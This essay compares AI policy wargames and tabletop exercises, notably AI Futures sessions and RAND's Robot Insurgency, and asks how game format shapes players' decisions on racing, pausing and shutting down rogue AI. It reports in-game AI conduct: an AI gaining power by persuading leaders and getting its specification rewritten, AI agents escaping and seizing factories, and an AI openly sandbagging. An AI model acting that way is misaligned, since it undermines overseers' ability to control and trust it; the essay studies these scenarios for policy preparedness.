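A little algebra shows how much the role description decides. Suppose the United States values winning the race at 1, an AI takeover at 0 and a shared pause at d. If it expects to beat China, and q is the chance that racing ends in a takeover, then racing is worth 1 − q. A pause is better when

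q > 1 − d.

If a shared pause is half as good as winning, a president prefers the pause only if he thinks a takeover is more likely than not. Telling the player that the president is extremely worried sets this probability, q, high and largely determines the player's choice before the first turn.

The variants are more useful for judging whether one cautious power is enough. China expects to lose a race, so it should accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the benefits. The United States has more computing power and can do without a deal, so a cautious China has little to offer it. Even in the first variant, where the Americans proposed the deal, China could not persuade economic partners such as Brazil to back its counterproposal, because they feared opposing the United States. This argument depends on assumptions about chips and alliances, which outsiders can check, and hardly at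 all on how bold the players were.

Still, the comparison rests on one session of each variant, with different players. The AI's goals also came from a random draw that included good, bad and mixed ones, and the AI in the second variant was very power-seeking, within some ethical limits. If half of all draws produced such an AI, chance would give two sessions different kinds of AI half the time. A successful pause would make the AI's goals matter less, but a fair comparison would use the same draw in both variants.

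China's player may have been too timid. Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, thought China could have pushed harder for an early deal, and said he would like to see whether it could "pull off a win". The scenario also began only about nine months before superintelligence. Each turn covered one to three months, which left three to nine turns to build an alliance against the world's strongest power.

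The rivalry between the two countries seems to recur even when the exercise is about another subject. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the animal welfare movement met in Warsaw to play a version adapted to factory farming. The game had four rounds in three hours, and its scenario began in 2029 with China exporting an AI-run system for raising chickens. An agreement to pause AI soon collapsed, and by the last round the two countries were close to a world war. An earlier run of the animal version had ended the same way.

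Few of these players probably came to Warsaw wanting to simulate a war, so it is hard to attribute the ending to their interests. It may come from the format, which gives two hostile governments a few turns and a known finish. It may also come from the shared starting assumptions about AI, or from a common belief that this is how such stories go. The organizers noted that the game was only as good as the players' ability to see things as their characters would.

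### A committee with nobody to beat

In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, no one played the rival. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and published the results that October. The players acted as the Principals Committee described earlier and advised a president whom nobody played.

The scenario has two turns. In the first, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, the committee learns that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and no one knows their goals.

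Fifty people took part, in groups of 11 to 14. Seven were current or former government principals, ten were government staff, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The officials came from the departments of War (formerly Defense), State, Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. The mix varied widely between groups. All 11 people in the fourth group had government experience, while nine of the 12 in the third were junior analysts.

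RAND asked for only light role-play, in which players represented the interests and responsibilities of their post but did not have to imitate anyone who had held it. A former deputy secretary could therefore answer more or less as herself, while a junior analyst had to guess what a cabinet member worries about.

In all four groups, the advice depended on who had carried out the attack. If it was China, players considered the attack an act of war and wanted to preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was an AI, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. They could not prepare to fight China and cooperate closely with it in the same week, so they looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting military communications and isolating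 data centers that the attack might have compromised.

The players feared another attack and didn't know whether one was coming, which made them more aggressive and inclined them towards preventive action, even if it was disruptive. Yet they hesitated over practical matters. Every group doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown of machines and infrastructure. Players wanted to know which systems were most dangerous, which companies owned them and what harm a shutdown would do to the economy.

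Players in two groups also disagreed about what to tell civilians, and neither group settled the question. Some suggested that people might help by destroying machines that could become dangerous. Others replied that vigilantes could wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis.

These results are better evidence of the problems a government would face than of how boldly it would act, which is what RAND wanted. Rich Girven of RAND describes the aim of the series as preparedness, not prediction, and counts players' "moments of hesitation" among the data. The researchers asked players what information, capabilities and plans they wished they had, so it is not surprising that players reported missing plans. That complaint deserves more weight from the group of 11 officials, who were in a position to know what plans exist, than from junior analysts.

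RAND's report has no section on limitations, but it includes several qualifications. The team made small changes to the scenario and the options between runs. The team calls the results an initial view and intends to judge which policies are best only after many more runs. RAND analysts who watched the sessions decided which issues had mattered most. The report doesn't discuss whether the players would have given the same advice in office.

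### Five differences at once

| Feature | AI Futures | RAND |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Rival governments and companies, plus a player for the AI | One committee and no rival team |
| Score | No published victory conditions, but players talk of winning | None |
| Time | About 30 minutes for one to three months | About an hour for each meeting, a week apart |
| Accountability | Players live with their decisions until the session ends | Players only advise, then review their first advice |
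| Foreknowledge | Play begins inside a published scenario | The series is about AGI, but the first turn conceals the attacker |

In the AI Futures exercise, a minute of play covers one to three days, so a ten-minute argument uses up at least ten days of simulated time. The RAND players, by contrast, take about as long over a decision as a real committee might take in one meeting, but they skip the work before the meeting because their imaginary staff has already prepared the options.

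In the first turn, all four RAND groups seriously argued over whether China or terrorists were responsible, although players invited to an exercise about the day after AGI might have been expected to guess early that it was a rogue AI. A player who expects a rogue AI will find an alarm much more convincing than they would in real life. Hiding the attacker's identity evidently preserved some real doubt, though Washington's habit of accusing China may also have helped.

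Accountability is weak in both formats. The RAND players had to review their own advice after learning the truth, which is a little like having to explain it. But a committee member can recommend a drastic step and leave it to the president to refuse. In the AI Futures exercise, the person who recommends a step usually also takes it, and faces the other players' response half an hour later.

Reckless racing is a regular part of the AI Futures sessions, where most games end in superintelligence and some in war, but it doesn't appear in RAND's report. The closest thing is a proposal, from at least some players in every group, to develop and deploy AI rapidly for defense against AI-enabled attacks. Rushing such systems into use during an AI outbreak could make things worse, but the players wanted to protect water and power plants rather than get ahead of anyone.

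This contrast fits the idea that rivals and the wish to win produce much of the recklessness, but it is only suggestive. The RAND players had no chance to race by releasing a model or skipping a safety test, because the AI had already escaped when their exercise began. They also faced a common enemy, which gives even hostile governments a reason to cooperate. And they were mostly policy analysts and officials, while the AI Futures exercise also attracts AI researchers and journalists. Any of these differences could explain the result even if the format had no effect.

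The RAND players were also aggressive. They had no rival team to play against, but they already saw China as a rival. When they suspected China, they discussed preempting it in the Taiwan Strait, which could start a war between nuclear powers.

A better test would have RAND's committee decide whether an American company should release a risky model while China is two months behind, still with no Chinese team in the room. Other groups would make the same decision against live Chinese players. If only those groups took the risk, the presence of an opponent would be the likely reason.

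### Shutting down machines and attacking data centers

Players in both exercises were willing to shut down or destroy the machines that an AI runs on. All four RAND groups wanted to shut down systems that the AI might have infected. In the second turn, all four wanted to attack the AI but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. In the AI Futures variant with a cautious China, conventional missile strikes destroyed data centers that held much of the world's computing power.

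The agreement of four RAND groups is weak evidence that most such groups would favor a shutdown. Even if only 47% would, four out of four would do so about 5% of the time. The groups also didn't have to think of a shutdown themselves, since according to RAND's summary of the scenario, the government is already considering a shutdown of digital systems in the first turn. When staff offer a drastic step as an option, it looks normal, and a player who picks it may just be choosing from the options given.

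The fixed script may also have encouraged escalation. In the second turn, AI agents spread around the world no matter what the committee recommended in the first. A group that had called for a sweeping shutdown, which might have worked in a real crisis, would see the situation get worse anyway and might reasonably move on to harsher measures.

Players also don't suffer from the shutdowns they order, and they know that an AI exercise probably contains a dangerous AI. Both facts should make them too willing to order a shutdown.

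The RAND players, on the other hand, worried a lot about side effects, and two groups raised civil rights when they discussed building shutdown switches into ordinary products. Some of that hesitation may be an artifact as well. Players in a two-hour exercise can ask for another analysis without making things worse, because the AI doesn't spread while they talk. If a real committee asked for the same analysis, the AI might take over many more servers before it was done.

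These games probably make the decision to shut down look easier than it is, and carrying it out look easier still. An AI Futures player can destroy a data center as soon as the facilitator accepts the strike. The RAND players kept asking who would switch off which machine, and some noted that a switch would have to be physically built in, since an AI that controlled the system might ignore any other kind. Those doubts are more useful than the recommendation because they would apply equally outside the game.

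The missile strikes destroyed much of the existing hardware, which made new chips from Taiwan far more important. This effect does not depend on the players' mood. To use hypothetical numbers, if Taiwan's factories add 3% to the world's computing power each month and strikes destroy two-thirds of the existing stock, a month's output equals 9% of what remains. Attacking data centers could therefore give both powers a stronger reason to fight over the island.

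### Advice from an AI

In the variant with a cautious China, the AI gained much of its power through persuasion, well before its persuasive ability was superhuman. Once AI passes a certain level of ability, a leader without an AI adviser is at a disadvantage, so everyone who matters has one. The AIs in the game then used every conflict between humans to advance their own aims. They could also persuade people to rewrite the specification, the document that sets out how an AI should behave, turning a fairly obedient system into a dangerous one.

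The players had some reason to trust the AI. The American companies had tested it for misalignment, but they mainly looked for flagrant misconduct, which it avoided. A real executive would probably also rely on a clean test result, so this part of the story could happen even if nobody were trying to win.

The persuasion is harder to judge because a human player cannot really be superhumanly persuasive, so somebody has to decide how well the AI's advice works. The president may follow it because the argument convinced her, because she thinks the real president would fall for it, or because the facilitator has ruled that the AI is very convincing. Only the first is a choice made under the AI's influence, and the notes may not show which reason applied. The participant who described the session was unsure whether real AIs will be as persuasive as the ones in these exercises.

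Players in other sessions made the opposite error. In one game, the Western AI was aligned, but the other players did not know it. Whenever they tried to get more work out of it, the AI announced that it was sandbagging, or deliberately performing below its ability. The other players were horrified and assumed it was misaligned. The AI's player said afterwards that the aim had been a smooth transition. The announcement was alarming in itself, but people are especially ready to suspect the worst when they know that the AI's goals were drawn from a list that includes bad ones.

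Real officials would have had months or years of mostly good advice from an AI adviser, and their colleagues would rely on it too, whereas players first meet theirs on the afternoon of the game. This should make players less trusting than officials, but a ruling that the AI is brilliant at persuasion makes them more trusting. The published accounts do not show which effect is larger.

RAND's exercise can't settle the matter because its AI never speaks or gives advice. The players wanted to understand its motives, capture copies of it to study and get help from AI companies. Their interest in using AI for cyberdefense does imply some trust that other AI systems would stay loyal. Schneider's players were more guarded and preferred that humans control AI weapons, but they were deciding about weapons, not advice.

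### Rulings in a hurry

Players can lose confidence in a game when the facilitator has no time to think. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* is about The Endgame, an exercise that about 40 people tested in Berkeley. A commenter on the post, who had also played an AI Futures game, complained that both games depended on the game master's quick, improvised decisions. The commenter wanted to trust that a creative strategy would get an accurate response. The commenter put The Endgame's length at an hour and a half, compared with more than six hours for the AI Futures session.

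Simple arithmetic explains the complaint. If a facilitator spends half of a 30-minute turn working out results, they have 75 seconds for each of 12 players. At the same rate, they would have about 22 seconds for each of the 40 players in each of the Endgame's three rounds. Nobody can work out in that time whether Brazil would defy the United States or how inspectors would verify a limit on chips.

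Simple moves probably have an advantage, because a facilitator can rule on a missile strike with a die roll, whereas a treaty raises many questions that he has to answer or ignore. If he is unsure, he may fall back on his own picture of how the future will go. Hurried rulings would then favor dramatic, one-sided actions over patient diplomacy, and players who notice will stop proposing diplomacy. The RAND exercise largely avoids this because its script is fixed and the committee's advice never needs a ruling, but this also means that its players have no effect on events.

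The Endgame also shows that removing the score does not guarantee restraint. It had no formal resources or victory conditions, and players could announce almost anything the game master would allow. The United States and China went to war early. Three players representing "the public" had little to do for two rounds except complain, and then launched a coup. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, written by a game designer, suggests that including only two states in a game may presuppose conflict between them. The war and the coup could both have come from boredom or from the lack of limits.

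The same designer is inclined to add victory conditions to a new version, because players need some kind of win to find the game satisfying. But the feature that keeps 40 people entertained for an evening may also make their decisions less believable, a conflict that many organizers must face.

### Other exercises with officials

A smaller exercise in April 2025 resembled both formats. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), participants at a Washington symposium played American agencies and foreign governments, including China, while ambiguous reports suggested that an AI company had lost control of a system. They had just studied the institute's research on AI risks, including malicious use and system failures. This preparation helps participants learn, but people who have just studied AI failures will find such a report more plausible than an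 official would during an ordinary workday.

RAND's format has since spread, with hundreds of simulations so far according to the page of its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. In April 2026, RAND published results from ten exercises, with 119 participants, on a scenario in which a virus that an AI had helped create was accidentally released. That is more than twice as many runs as Robot Insurgency had, and enough to start comparing groups of officials with groups of analysts.

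*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three similar sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. Sessions like these could show whether officials elsewhere are as ready to shut systems down as the Americans were. But there was only one session in each country, so a difference between Germany and France might only reflect who took part.

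In METR (2026), three researchers at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, played themselves for two hours, with their actual priorities. They pretended to have AI systems that could handle tasks that take a person about 200 hours, while the rest of the world had systems limited to tasks that take about 12 hours. The aim was to learn how they would organize their work and how much faster they would go.

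The players didn't have to guess how a president thinks, and they made ordinary decisions with ordinary stakes, so the gap between play and reality is probably small. The gap may also be measurable. METR expected such systems to exist 12 to 18 months later, some time in 2027. If they arrive, the same three people could compare what they did in the game with what they do at work.
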